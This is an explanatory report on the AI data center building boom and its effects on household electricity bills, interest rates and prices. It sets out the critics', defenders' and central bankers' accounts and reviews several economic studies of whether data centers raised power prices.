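# AI investment, household costs and the political backlash

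## The AI building boom and how its costs reach households

Training and running large AI models takes enormous amounts of computation. This happens in data centers, which are warehouse-sized buildings full of computer chips, with their own cooling systems and heavy electrical equipment. A few American companies build most of them. The largest, often called hyperscalers, are Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The money they spend on buildings, chips and power equipment counts as capital spending because it buys assets that last for years.

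Building on this scale takes electricity, credit, materials and workers that other people also want, and many Americans now suspect that they are paying for it. Their reaction could affect compute governance and AI safety law, which have little to do with household bills. Compute governance means overseeing AI by tracking or limiting the computing power that developers use to build and run it. AI safety law addresses severe harms from advanced AI systems, not where data centers are built or who pays for their power.

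### How much money, and what it buys

According to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026), the five companies' capital spending was $200 billion in 2024 and will approach $1 trillion by 2027. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the bank, compares this with total private investment in the United States, about $5.5 trillion a year, which includes all the houses, factories, machines and software the private sector buys. McKay puts the AI builders' share at 20 percent, although $1 trillion is closer to 18 percent of $5.5 trillion. Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year, is roughly $32 trillion, so $1 trillion is about 3 percent of it.

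Those figures date from August, and the companies have since reported another quarter. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, an investor's running tally of earnings reports, adds up the four biggest spenders:

| Company | Spent, July–September 2026 | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7bn | $200bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | $51.4bn | $175–185bn | $195–205bn |
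| Microsoft | $45.2bn | $140bn or more (estimate) | $170bn |
| Meta | $34.9bn | $115–135bn | $135–145bn |
| Total | $210bn | about $640bn | $720–740bn |

The quarterly total was 84 percent higher than a year before. But Microsoft trimmed its plan by $5 billion in October, which it attributed to outside suppliers delivering capacity late. The company said demand still exceeds supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

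Oracle, which keeps a different financial year, spent $55.7 billion in the year to May 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more*) and $28.5 billion in the following three months (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Oracle Q1 FY2027*). With Oracle included, the five companies are on course to spend about $800 billion in 2026. That is close to an analysts' forecast of $790 billion for technology infrastructure that year, up from $404 billion in 2025 and rising to $1.2 trillion in 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Alphabet alone may spend $300 billion next year, according to another forecast (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). So the August projection already looks low.

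Tallies of capital spending differ, partly because sources define it differently. Fitzgerald's tally, which includes finance leases (long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases), implies about $250 billion in 2024 for four companies, more than the Minneapolis Fed gives for five. Spending has tripled or quadrupled in two years, depending on whose starting figure is used.

Alphabet, which gives a breakdown of its spending, puts more money into equipment than buildings. Fitzgerald quotes the company as saying that about 65 percent of its technical spending last quarter went to servers and networking gear, which have useful lives of around six years, and 35 percent to data centers, whose parts last from seven to 40 years. A company that wants to keep its computing power current therefore has to replace the equipment within a decade, while the building and its grid connection may outlast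 several generations of chips.

Company totals are only a rough guide to what AI costs the American economy. Amazon's $220 billion also pays for robots, semiconductors and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Some of the building happens abroad, and many of the chips come from Asia. For these reasons, McKay's 20 percent overstates AI's share of domestic investment. But the totals also leave out some spending by others. Meta has taken a 20 percent stake in data center projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion, and will rent the finished buildings, so other investors put up most of that money. The totals also exclude what utilities spend on power plants and lines to serve the new sites, as well as purchases that companies have committed to but not yet paid for. Alphabet had $924 billion of these commitments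 at the end of September. The companies once paid for nearly all of their investment out of profits but now borrow for a growing part of it. Alphabet's capital spending last quarter equaled 121 percent of its operating cash flow (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*).

AI investment of a few percent of GDP is large compared with the economy's growth, which is itself only a few percent a year. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, estimated in November that AI investment had supplied roughly 65 percent of US growth over the previous three quarters (Lichtenberg 2026, *‘Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers’*). He added that the true share is probably somewhat smaller, because GDP counts only domestic production and so excludes imported equipment.

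### Why data centers are unusual electricity customers

Oracle delivered 850 megawatts (850,000 kilowatts) of data center capacity in a single quarter, according to 凤凰网's *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on CNBC. At full load, that capacity would use as much electricity as about 700,000 American homes, which each draw a little over one kilowatt on average over the year. A single large campus can need several hundred megawatts at one point on the grid. Utilities used to see demand grow that much only as a whole city filled up over many years.

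Developers also tend to build near one another because they all look for fiber-optic lines, flat land, favorable tax terms and substations with spare capacity. This concentrates electricity demand in a few counties, and the power lines serving those counties can run out of capacity while the wider grid still has plenty of power.

Households use the most electricity on hot afternoons and cold mornings and little at four in the morning, so much of the grid sits idle much of the time. A data center draws power day and night. This helps other customers because the data center pays toward equipment that would otherwise sit idle. But unless it can switch off on request, it also adds to demand in the peak hour of the year, and the grid operator must have enough power plants to cover that hour.

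Finally, data centers can be built faster than the power infrastructure they need. A developer can put up a data center in about two years, but a gas-fired power plant usually takes longer, and a long transmission line can take a decade, much of it spent on permits. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds, D'Innocenzio reports, which works out at some 6,000 a day. Some developers try to avoid the wait by arranging their own gas supply, but that can be delayed too. Construction of a pipeline to feed Oracle's New Mexico site had reportedly fallen behind by September, though Oracle said it saw no sign that the project would miss its schedule.

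### The electricity bill

A household's monthly electricity bill is roughly the kilowatt-hours it used times the retail price, plus a fixed charge. The retail price covers several costs, and a new data center affects each one differently.

One part pays for energy, the electricity itself. In much of the United States, generators sell it wholesale through an auction. The grid operator accepts their offers in order, from cheapest to most expensive, until supply meets demand. The last offer accepted sets the price for all the accepted offers. When a large new customer arrives, the operator has to accept more expensive offers, and every buyer in the area pays the higher price until somebody builds cheaper supply.

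Another part of the bill pays for capacity. Some power plants run for only a few dozen hours a year, and energy sales alone may not keep them open. Several regions therefore pay plants to be available at times of peak demand, and set the price in a separate auction, often held well before the year it covers. As an illustration, a household responsible for 3 kilowatts of the peak would pay about $9 a month at a capacity price of $100 per megawatt per day, and about $27 at $300. Nobody can build a power plant in time for the next auction, so a small shortage can raise the price sharply. The auction also relies on demand forecasts, so a data center can raise the price before it is built.

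The third large part covers the wires: high-voltage transmission lines and the local poles, cables and transformers. One company normally owns the wires in a given place, so regulators set what it may charge. In simplified form the sum is

price per kilowatt-hour = (running costs + depreciation + taxes + allowed return × money invested) ÷ kilowatt-hours sold

A data center raises both a utility's costs and the number of kilowatt-hours it sells, so the average cost per kilowatt-hour can fall or rise. Suppose a utility has yearly wires costs of $1 billion and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, an average of 10 cents each. A new data center buys another 2 billion. If serving it costs $100 million a year, the average falls to 9.2 cents, but at $400 million a year it rises to 11.7 cents. The regulator separately decides how much each class of customer pays relative to that average.

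Many states, particularly in the Southeast and the West, don't use auctions. One utility owns both the power plants and the wires, and a state commission sets a price to cover the cost of both. The same fraction then applies to the plants. Taxes, public programs and the cost of storm or wildfire damage make up the rest of the bill, and can raise it even where there are no data centers.

### The cost of borrowing

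A central bank manages a country's money, and its main tool is the policy rate. In the United States, the Federal Reserve (the Fed) sets a target range for the interest rate on overnight loans between banks. The range was 3.75 to 4 percent in October 2026, after an increase in September. When inflation runs above the Fed's goal of 2 percent a year, the Fed raises the rate. Loans become more expensive, households and businesses put off purchases, and sellers find it harder to raise prices. In a slump, the Fed lowers the rate to encourage borrowing and spending.

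A policy rate is high or low relative to the neutral rate, or r-star, which is the real interest rate (the rate after subtracting inflation) at which the economy runs at its potential with stable inflation. If the neutral rate is 1 percent and inflation is 2 percent, a policy rate of 3 percent neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. If the neutral rate rises to 1.5 percent, the same policy rate becomes a mild stimulus, and the Fed has to raise it to 3.5 percent to make it neutral again. Nobody can observe r-star, so economists estimate it from models, and their estimates are often far apart.

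Rates on credit cards and many business loans follow the Fed's policy rate within weeks. Fixed mortgage rates follow the yields on long-term government bonds instead. The yield on a ten-year bond is the average policy rate investors expect over the ten years plus a term premium, the extra yield they demand for holding one long bond rather than a series of short ones. Mortgage rates can therefore rise even when the Fed leaves its policy rate unchanged.

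AI investment could raise interest rates in several ways at once. When many companies want to invest, the demand for savings rises, and with it the neutral rate. If the building also drives up prices, the Fed may respond with a higher policy rate. And if the companies sell many long bonds, investors may want a larger premium to hold them. The Minneapolis Fed describes the surge as a strong force toward higher real rates "all else equal", but a fall in some other kind of investment can cancel the effect. For a family taking out a 30-year mortgage of $400,000, a rate of 6.5 percent instead of 6 adds about $130 to the monthly payment. Higher rates will keep some families from buying and some builders from building. Economists call this crowding out, in which one borrower or sector takes up funds, labor or materials and displaces investment elsewhere.

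### The prices of goods, labor and land

The last way the boom can raise household costs is through competition for things that both data center builders and other people want. Gomes (2026), in *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom*, lists construction, semiconductors, electricity and skilled labor among the resources the boom is already absorbing. Memory chip factories can't raise output in the short run, so if AI companies outbid laptop and phone makers, those makers pay more or go without. Fewer electricians are available to wire houses when some are working on data centers. Land near substations gets more expensive, and rents in a small town may rise when a construction crew arrives. Over time, higher prices draw in new factories and electricians, and AI may make some things cheaper to produce.

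Whether any of this shows up as inflation depends on how statisticians measure it. They track the prices of many goods and services and weight each by its share of household spending. Electricity makes up roughly 2.5 percent of the consumer price index (CPI), so a 10 percent rise in electricity prices raises the index by about a quarter of a percent. The Fed defines its inflation goal by a second measure, the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), which the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes. Economists also watch a "core" version that excludes food and energy, whose prices are volatile. The BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that the PCE index rose at an annual rate of 2.1 percent and the core version at 2.5 percent.

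A broader index in the same release, which covers everything that American households, businesses and governments buy, rose by 2.7 percent. Higher server prices raise this index directly, but they affect the PCE index only if companies pass the cost on to consumers. Core inflation excludes electricity bills. Neither the CPI nor the PCE index includes mortgage interest or land prices, and both are national averages, so a jump in rents in one rural county has no visible effect on them.

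## The rival accounts of who gains and who pays

Electricity prices and interest rates have risen, and nobody in this argument denies it. People disagree about how much of the rise comes from AI, who is paying for it and whether it will last.

### The critics

Several Democrats campaigned against data centers in the 2026 midterm elections. Abdul El-Sayed, who won in Michigan, said that "people really effing hate data centers." Sherrod Brown won back a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his opponent "the face of data centers", as Gioino reports in *Voters want relief from rising power bills* (2026).

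Critics of data centers argue that they go up faster than the power plants to serve them, so every customer in the region pays more for electricity. In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, cited utility bills when she halted construction of the largest data centers for a year. More Perfect Union, a labor-focused media outlet, says the effect on prices is "not a matter of debate", according to *Contrary to Evidence, Trump Energy Secretary Says Data Centers Are Best Tool*, a report from the progressive news site Common Dreams.

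Critics also argue that the companies don't pay for everything utilities build on their behalf. The utility recovers any unpaid costs from its other customers. Gioino cites an estimate by Cornell researchers that operators cover only about 38 percent of the infrastructure costs linked to their growth. Some of the anger is directed at the utilities. Consumer Reports' *Inside the Energy Affordability Crisis* contrasts soaring bills with the utilities' "huge profits". Regulators let a utility earn a return on the money it invests, so it can profit from a new power line even when households pay for much of it.

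Consumer advocates don't trust the companies to fix this voluntarily. In March, seven AI companies signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to pay for the power upgrades their data centers need. But Matthew Freedman, a staff attorney at the Utility Reform Network, a California consumer group, said the signers were opposing state measures that would hold them to that promise (Fortune, 2026).

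The claim that households subsidize some of the world's richest companies combines two complaints. If a utility builds a power line for a data center and bills households for part of it, that is a subsidy. If the data center bids up the price of power at auction, households pay more, but so does the data center, and the extra money goes to the owners of power plants. A rule that makes data centers pay for their own lines would fix the first problem but not the second.

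Critics also complain about loans, using an argument from economists. The biggest AI builders have been spending with little regard to borrowing costs, according to *Fed officials flag AI boom as inflation driver before October vote* (Almazora, 2026). Economists therefore expect that when the Fed raises rates to cool the economy, the strain will fall on small businesses, households that depend on credit and companies outside the AI supply chain. A family might then pay more for a car loan because of AI spending that the higher rate barely slows. But Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, warned in October that the AI spending boom is not immune to higher borrowing costs, according to *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh’s warning to AI investors* (Estrada, 2026).

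### The defenders

Energy Secretary Chris Wright takes nearly the opposite view. According to Common Dreams, he told Fox News the day after Hochul's order that data centers were "the greatest tool we have right now" for stopping the rise in power prices and would eventually bring them down. He has also called them a "massive force to reduce the price of electricity". *Data Centers and Electricity Prices* (McDonald, 2026) contrasts that claim with midterm ads claiming the opposite.

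Wright did not explain on Fox how this would work. The usual explanation is that extra sales spread a utility's fixed costs over more kilowatt-hours. Michael Giberson of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, writes that rates have so far mostly risen more slowly in the states with the fastest-growing power use than elsewhere. But the full title of his *Low-Energy Friday* article says that growing use lowers rates "until it doesn't". Spreading costs works best while the grid has spare capacity.

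Wright wants to build more supply. He told Fox that prices would stop rising "very soon" and fall later in President Trump's term if the administration kept up its policy of "energy addition", according to Fox Business' *Energy secretary says electricity prices will drop under Trump administration policies*. Under the pledge, the companies must build, bring or buy new power for their data centers, pay for all the delivery upgrades they require and negotiate separate rates, according to the Department of Energy's *Powering America’s AI Future*. But Wright has acknowledged that the government has no formal way to monitor or enforce these promises, Bisnow's *Energy Secretary* reports. That weakens his case, because data centers can hold down other customers' bills only if they pay at least what it costs to serve them.

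Defenders also say that data centers get the blame for other people's decisions. Wright attributed New York's high prices to its ban on fracking, a blocked gas pipeline and a state climate law, and said they had "nothing to do with data centers". A broader version of the argument is that tariffs on equipment, fuel prices and the replacement of old wires would cost money even without AI. Some of these pressures are real. The Iran war, which began in February, caused a historic oil supply shock, according to ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026). But American power plants burn very little oil, so the shock explains gasoline prices much better than electricity prices.

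Finally, defenders cite national and local benefits. AI spending has helped lift the US economy in recent quarters, according to ABC News. Wright told Congress that stopping the investment would be "a loss to America," FedScoop reports. The Energy Department says the country that leads in AI will control economic development and military power. It also lists local benefits, including more than $875 million in data center tax revenue for Loudoun County, Virginia, in a single year.

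Gioino writes that building-trades unions, which represent workers such as electricians and pipefitters, see the projects as a jobs bonanza. The department expects one power and data center complex in Ohio to create 10,000 construction jobs and a little over 2,000 permanent ones, which helps explain why construction workers are the most enthusiastic. Critics could accept all of this and still object, since a project can enrich a county and its electricians while raising power bills for families in other counties.

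### The central bankers

Many central bankers agree with the critics that AI investment is raising prices now, but allow that AI may bring costs down later. Building a data center uses chips, copper and electricians' time, but the center adds to what the economy can produce only once businesses have learned to use its computing power well. Until then, spending grows faster than the supply of things to buy, and prices rise.

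Fed governor Lisa Cook said in May that investment demand seemed to be raising prices for chips, software, construction labor, electricity and water (Axios, *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits*, 2026). Alberto Musalem, president of the St. Louis Fed, thought it too risky to count on future productivity to solve today's inflation. Mary Daly of the San Francisco Fed was more hopeful, seeing "green shoots", but said companies were telling her they hadn't seen the productivity yet.

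By October, Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, was worried that the price increases had spread well beyond data centers and their suppliers. In remarks that Almazora quotes, he said it was starting to feel like "aggregate overheating". Business owners in his district were competing with tech companies for "the same electricians, the same components, the same land, the same construction". Goolsbee thinks this kind of inflation is harder to wait out than an oil shock, because overheated demand does not fade on its own as supply shocks usually do.

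A central bank that accepts this account still has to guess how large each effect will be and when it will arrive. Axios' *Why AI makes central banking tougher* (2026) points out that if the bank overestimates the gains in supply, it may leave interest rates too low and feed inflation. If it underestimates them, it may cause an unnecessary recession.

### How Kevin Warsh's view changed

Warsh, who took over the Fed in May 2026, started out much closer to the defenders. In a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed in late 2025, he wrote that AI would be a "significant disinflationary force", meaning it would slow the rise in prices. If workers can produce more with the same resources, the economy can grow faster without shortages, and the Fed has room to cut rates.

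Warsh's model was Alan Greenspan, the Fed chair who urged colleagues to be patient during the internet boom of the 1990s. Warsh credited that patience with a stronger economy and more stable prices. But the policy rate was about 5 percent at the time, according to Market Realist's *Trump's Fed chair pick says AI can help reduce interest rates*, so the example supports holding rates steady more than cutting them. In a survey of 45 academic economists reported by GlobeSt (2026), only 13 percent expected AI to lower inflation by more than 0.2 percentage points.

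As the nominee, Warsh said AI investment would add a few tenths of a percent to demand and could have a considerably bigger effect on supply, according to Newsquawk.

At Warsh's first press conference as chair, on June 17, a reporter asked whether he still thought productivity was a reason to lower rates. Warsh spoke of AI's long-run promise and left the question of timing to a task force. When asked next whether AI was adding more to demand or to supply, he said the demand was already visible in GDP, while supply growth would probably "take longer". He called it "a race between supply and demand" (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference*, 2026).

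He went further in July, when senators asked him whether AI would raise measured prices over the next 12 months and he answered, "I suspect it will." But he did not think a one-time change was necessarily inflationary, because supply would respond, according to Axios' *Warsh* (2026). By this reasoning, chip prices can jump once and then level off as new factories open, and the Fed does not need to counter the jump. Goolsbee in effect rejected that view in October when he talked of overheating.

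By late August, Warsh was treating the productivity boom as an open question. In his Jackson Hole speech to central bankers, *In Our Time*, Warsh (2026) asked whether AI would cause a large and lasting rise in productivity, "And if so, when?" He said the Fed should focus mainly on prices, and it raised rates in September. In Bangkok on October 16, he said a central banker has "got to recognize this as a shock" and that it was obviously hitting demand before supply, according to ABC News. Kurtenbach (2026) reports in *Fed chair Warsh says price stability is key* that Warsh also named AI investment as one cause of higher inflation.

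In Bangkok, Warsh still expected AI to bring a "huge benefit" in time, and *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed* (Levin, 2026) describes the disinflation thesis as a long-run bet. But he has given up, at least for now, the idea that the benefit will come soon enough to offset the demand. He may not be entirely comfortable with the new position. In a speech on AI on November 16, he discussed job losses and a possible fall in the stock market but did not mention inflation, which many of his colleagues were stressing (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*).

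### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement about electricity is over what power would cost if nobody had built the data centers. Rising bills can't settle it, because prices might have risen faster without the extra sales, as Wright's argument implies, or hardly at all, as the critics believe.

Households can lose even when the average price falls, depending on how regulators divide the cost of the grid. In the earlier example, a data center that buys 2 billion kilowatt-hours and costs the utility $100 million a year to serve lowers the average wires cost from 10 cents to 9.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the data center pays that average, so does everyone else. If it negotiates a rate of 4 cents, it contributes only $80 million, and everyone else's price rises to 10.2 cents. Other customers break even if it pays 5 cents. The defenders' argument therefore holds only if new demand lowers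 the average cost and data centers pay enough of the total.

Accounts differ on how much of the rise in interest rates to attribute to AI. OMFIF's *Jackson Hole 2026* (2026), a commentary from a central banking think tank, names government borrowing as the main cause of high long-term yields and AI demand as one of several others. According to Rugaber, Fed Vice Chair Philip Jefferson said in November that permanently faster productivity growth could also raise interest rates, because companies could want to invest and borrow more. Goods could then become cheaper while mortgages did not, contrary to what Warsh originally expected.

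The timing of the productivity gains matters to all of these accounts because it determines how long households would face higher costs before any relief. American productivity has grown by about 2.4 percent a year over the past three years, compared with 1.5 percent in the 2010s. But the improvement began before most companies had adopted AI, Axios notes, so it is hard to tell how much AI contributed. Economists surveyed by the World Economic Forum this spring expected most sectors to wait another two years for notable gains from AI, longer than they had predicted in January.

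## Whether data centers have raised electricity prices

American households paid 33 percent more per kilowatt-hour in 2025 than in 2019, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), a government research center, as reported by Utility Dive (2026). Most of that was general inflation. After adjusting for inflation, the average price for all customers was 3 percent higher than in 2019, and nearly all of that real increase came in 2025, when the price rose 2.6 percent.

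Many factors besides data centers moved electricity prices between 2021 and 2025. Rhodium Group's *Caught in the Current* (2026) lists volatile natural gas prices and much higher spending on local distribution networks among the main ones. Estimates of how much data centers contributed depend a good deal on whether researchers look at wholesale or retail prices.

### Prices near data centers

The widely repeated figure of a 267 percent rise in wholesale electricity prices near data centers over five years seems to come from a 2025 Bloomberg analysis, which gave it as the largest increase, not a typical one. AllMind AI's *Where AI data centers are reducing power bills*, a summary of an NPR economics podcast episode, presents it as the general increase.

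Even an accurate figure for how much power prices rose near data centers can't show that data centers caused the increase, because it compares each place only with its own past. Suppose power at a substation near a data center cost $20 per megawatt-hour in 2020 and $73 in 2025, a rise of 265 percent. If the price at a similar substation with no data center nearby went from $20 to $70 because natural gas became more expensive, the data center accounts for about $3 of the $53 rise. Measuring from 2020 also makes increases look large almost everywhere, because the pandemic cut demand for power that year and gas was unusually cheap.

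Developers may also choose places where power was already more expensive. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026) reports that industrial customers paid an average of 8.07 cents per kilowatt-hour in counties with existing or planned data centers and 7.70 cents in other counties. But the counties with data centers had seven times as many people, so the gap may have nothing to do with the data centers. If developers instead build where they expect power to stay cheap, data centers will look harmless even if they push prices up. The Institute for Energy Research's *Have data centers increased the price of electricity* (2026) treats the question as one that "state-level data can test", but a simple comparison of states has the same weakness.

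Angela Ryu and Shon Hiatt of the University of Southern California tried to deal with part of this problem. They took the change in wholesale prices after a data center began operating and subtracted the change over the same period at similar locations without one. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a national rise in gas prices. NCEA's *Rising Electricity Rates*, a brief that Hiatt co-wrote for the National Center for Energy Analytics, gives their results. (The center blames solar and wind power for much of the rise in rates, so it has its own side in the argument.)

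Ryu and Hiatt studied individual points on California's high-voltage grid. The congestion charge, which buyers pay where the lines are too full to bring in cheaper power, rose by $2.30 per megawatt-hour (0.23 cents per kilowatt-hour) in the year after a location's first data center opened. The average increase across all openings was $1.45 per megawatt-hour. Utilities spread the increase over their whole territory.

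Ryu and Hiatt also studied 55 larger price zones in about 30 states. In the year after a data center arrived, the total wholesale price in its zone rose by $3.44 per megawatt-hour, and the energy part of that price rose by $5.43. The energy figure is hard to interpret because a grid operator normally sets the energy part for its whole system at once, so a data center can't raise it in one zone alone. The estimate must come partly from comparing different grids or different periods, and differences in weather or local fuel costs could have affected it. Ryu and Hiatt adjusted for the national benchmark price of gas, which helps, but local gas can cost much more than the benchmark when pipelines are full.

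### Simulating the grid without data centers

Kay and Taylor, of the Dallas Fed, and Reaser, of the University of California, Davis, took a different approach and rebuilt the wholesale market in a computer model. They began by working out what it costs each fuel-burning generating unit to produce one more megawatt-hour:

cost = fuel burned per megawatt-hour × fuel price + other running costs + pollution permits

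The 3,368 units active in 2025 averaged $31 for coal, $47 for natural gas and $356 for oil. Gas units ranged from $14 to $558. Ranked from cheapest to most expensive, the units form a supply curve that stays fairly flat for a long way and then rises sharply.

The model has 22 regions. For each region and each hour from January 2021 to September 2025, the researchers solved for the cheapest way to meet demand. In symbols, they chose the output q of every unit to

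minimize Σ c × q, subject to Σ q = D and 0 ≤ q ≤ K

where c is the unit's cost and K is the most it can produce in that hour, after an allowance for maintenance and random breakdowns. D is the demand that remains once wind, solar, hydroelectric and nuclear plants have produced what they can. The solution also gives the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour, which serves as the region's wholesale price. It is roughly the cost of the last unit switched on, as in the auctions that grid operators run.

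Kay and colleagues estimated the effect of data centers by subtracting the centers' electricity use from total demand and solving their model again. If the last unit needed in a given hour costs $45 per megawatt-hour with the data centers and $42 without them, the data centers have added $3 to the price of every megawatt-hour sold in that hour.

Nobody outside the industry knows how much electricity the data centers actually use. About two-thirds of them report their maximum power draw, and the researchers estimated the rest from each site's age and characteristics. They then ran four scenarios:

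- **High:** every data center runs at full power all the time. The researchers consider this very unlikely and use it as an upper limit.
- **Mid-range, spread evenly:** use matches industry averages, with centers that train AI models running constantly and others running at lower rates around the clock.
- **Mid-range, daytime peak:** total use is the same, but the centers that don't train models run only during business hours.
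- **Low:** use is half the evenly spread mid-range level.

Across these scenarios, data centers raised wholesale prices by an average of 2 to 6 percent nationwide. By the third quarter of 2025, the increase was between $0.50 and $2 per megawatt-hour. It had been between $1 and $5 in the summer of 2022, even though there were fewer data centers then, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had driven up the price of gas and so the cost of running the extra plants needed to serve them. The same data center demand therefore raises prices more when fuel is expensive. Generation costs also rose by a larger percentage in spring and fall, when many plants close for maintenance, than in summer.

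The effect varies widely by region. In the mid-range scenarios, data centers added about $5 per megawatt-hour in Virginia and the Carolinas, an increase of more than 10 percent, and about $4 in the Pacific Northwest. They added less than $1 in Texas, even though it has more data center capacity than any region except Virginia and the Carolinas. Kay and colleagues think this is because Texas has led the country in building new supply. California has some of the highest retail prices in the country, but data centers added less than $0.75 there even in the high scenario.

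A household in the Virginia-Carolinas region that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay $4.50 more each month if its utility passed on the whole $5 per megawatt-hour. Based on the national figures for late 2025, the increase would be between 45 cents and $1.80.

Much of this cost comes from where companies put their data centers. The Virginia-Carolinas region had 39 percent of data center computing in 2024 and most of 2025, and Texas had 12 percent. Kay and colleagues calculated that a planner who considered only the running costs of power plants would have put less than 1 percent in the Virginia-Carolinas region and 49 percent in Texas, saving roughly $50 million to $100 million a month. Developers also have to consider fiber, customers, land and workers, so they are unlikely to follow this allocation.

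Higher prices also benefit the owners of power plants. From 2021 to September 2025, in the daytime-peak scenario, data centers raised payments to fuel-burning plants by $34.4 billion and those plants' running costs by $21.8 billion. Kay and colleagues describe the $12.6 billion difference as a transfer from buyers to suppliers, though data centers are among the buyers. About $7 billion of it arose in areas without competitive wholesale markets, where regulated utilities charge for their actual costs, so the gains should eventually return to customers. The $5.6 billion from areas with competitive markets is a better estimate of a lasting transfer.

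The model matches average prices well. Excluding the most extreme 1 percent of hours at each end, actual prices averaged $40.31 per megawatt-hour and modeled prices averaged $38.98. But actual prices varied about twice as much as modeled ones. The model misses many price spikes because it omits the cost of starting up plants and the limits on power lines within each region. Extra demand matters most during those spikes, which suggests the estimates for strained regions are too low.

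Other assumptions could bias the results in either direction. Kay and colleagues hold power trading between regions at its actual level, so the model meets all data center demand with local plants. This probably overstates the local price effect in regions that import power and understates it in regions that export. The simulated grid without data centers also has the same power plants as the real one. If some owners built plants or kept old ones open because of data centers, prices without data centers would have been higher than the model implies, and the true effect smaller. New plants take years to build, so this is a minor problem for 2021 to 2025 and a larger one for forecasts.

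### Retail prices across the states

None of these wholesale estimates includes the cost of wires, which makes up much of a household's bill. Studies of retail prices do include it, and the national ones suggest the opposite effect on prices.

Michael Giberson points out that rates have mostly risen more slowly in states with growing power use, and LBNL's researchers found the same for the years up to 2024. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review by the energy consulting firm E3, notes an exception in the territory of PJM Interconnection, which runs the country's largest wholesale market and includes Virginia. The general pattern fits the argument that new customers help pay for the grid, but companies may instead have moved to places where power was getting relatively cheaper.

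In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) tried to separate these explanations. Watten and Blanford work at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which utilities fund. Utilities earn more when electricity demand grows, so the method deserves a close look.

Watten and colleagues use an instrumental variable, which is something that influences where data centers go but has no other connection to electricity prices. They chose the length of the interstate highways planned for each state in 1947. Companies laid much of the country's fiber-optic cable along these highways, and data centers need fiber. Electricity prices in 2024 could not have influenced the 1947 plan. So if states with more planned highway attracted more data centers and also ended up with lower prices, the researchers attribute the lower prices to the data centers.

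In simplified form, they estimated

ln(household revenue) = a × ln(household sales) + b × ln(data center capacity) + adjustments

Household revenue is the money utilities collect from homes, and household sales are the kilowatt-hours those homes buy. With sales held fixed, a 1 percent change in revenue means a 1 percent change in the average price. The second logarithm would be undefined for states with no data centers, so the paper uses a similar function that allows zeros. It also adjusts for population, economic output, year and region. The sample covers the 48 mainland states from 2015 to 2024.

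The estimate of b was -0.035. Watten and colleagues describe this as a 3.5 percent fall in household prices when data center capacity doubles, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.4 to 12.1 percent. The 3.5 percent figure is a little high because the equation uses logarithms. Doubling capacity multiplies the price by 2 to the power of -0.035, or 0.976, which is a fall of 2.4 percent.

Watten and colleagues say in a plain-language brief that data center growth from 2019 to 2024 lowered the average household's electricity price by about 6 percent. They got this number by applying an estimate based on the full ten years of data to the growth in the last five. When they used only data from 2019 to 2024, the estimate was half as large, which would make the fall closer to 3 percent.

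One weakness of the highway instrument is that its statistical link to data center capacity is rather weak. Economists usually want an F statistic, which measures the strength of this link, of at least 10, and the main estimate has 7.9. This alone doesn't invalidate the result, because the confidence interval already allows for a weak instrument and the F statistic is 21.6 in the shorter sample.

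It is harder to believe that highways are connected with electricity prices only through fiber, and no statistical test can rule out other connections. Highways also influenced where factories, warehouses and suburbs went, and the adjustments for population and output capture only part of that. The length of a state's highways depends on its size, too, and two states with equal populations and economies but different areas can have very different costs for wires and different access to wind, gas and building land.

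Another problem is that the 1947 highway plan never changes, so it can't explain why prices in a state changed from year to year. For the same reason, the researchers could not use it while also adjusting for permanent differences between states, so they adjusted for differences between 16 regions instead. California, Florida, New York and Texas are each their own region and contribute almost nothing to the highway comparison. The result depends on comparisons within the other regions, such as Virginia with the Carolinas, or Ohio with Kentucky and West Virginia.

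When Watten and colleagues dropped the instrument and compared each state with its own past, b was only -0.003. For changes from one year to the next, it was zero, with very little uncertainty. They suggest that data centers take time to lower prices, which could be right, since utilities need more than a year to rebuild a grid. But the same results would appear if data centers had no effect and states with more highways had lower prices for some reason that predates them.

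The study is stronger evidence that data centers did not cause a large national increase in retail prices before 2025 than that they lowered prices. None of its main estimates is positive. In Virginia, where data centers use more than a fifth of the electricity, prices rose by close to the national average. California had little data center growth, but its average price rose by about 40 percent from 2019 to 2024, largely because of wildfires. If data centers had been a leading cause of higher retail prices in those years, prices should have risen more in states like Virginia than in states like California.

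### Counties and small utilities

A state average can miss a price increase in the few places where data centers cluster. Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech and Yiyang Zeng followed electricity prices in counties before and after data centers opened. Prices rose by about 5 percent in the areas where they could measure the effect cleanly, according to *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?*, Georgia Tech's own account of the work. That would add $7.50 to a $150 monthly bill.

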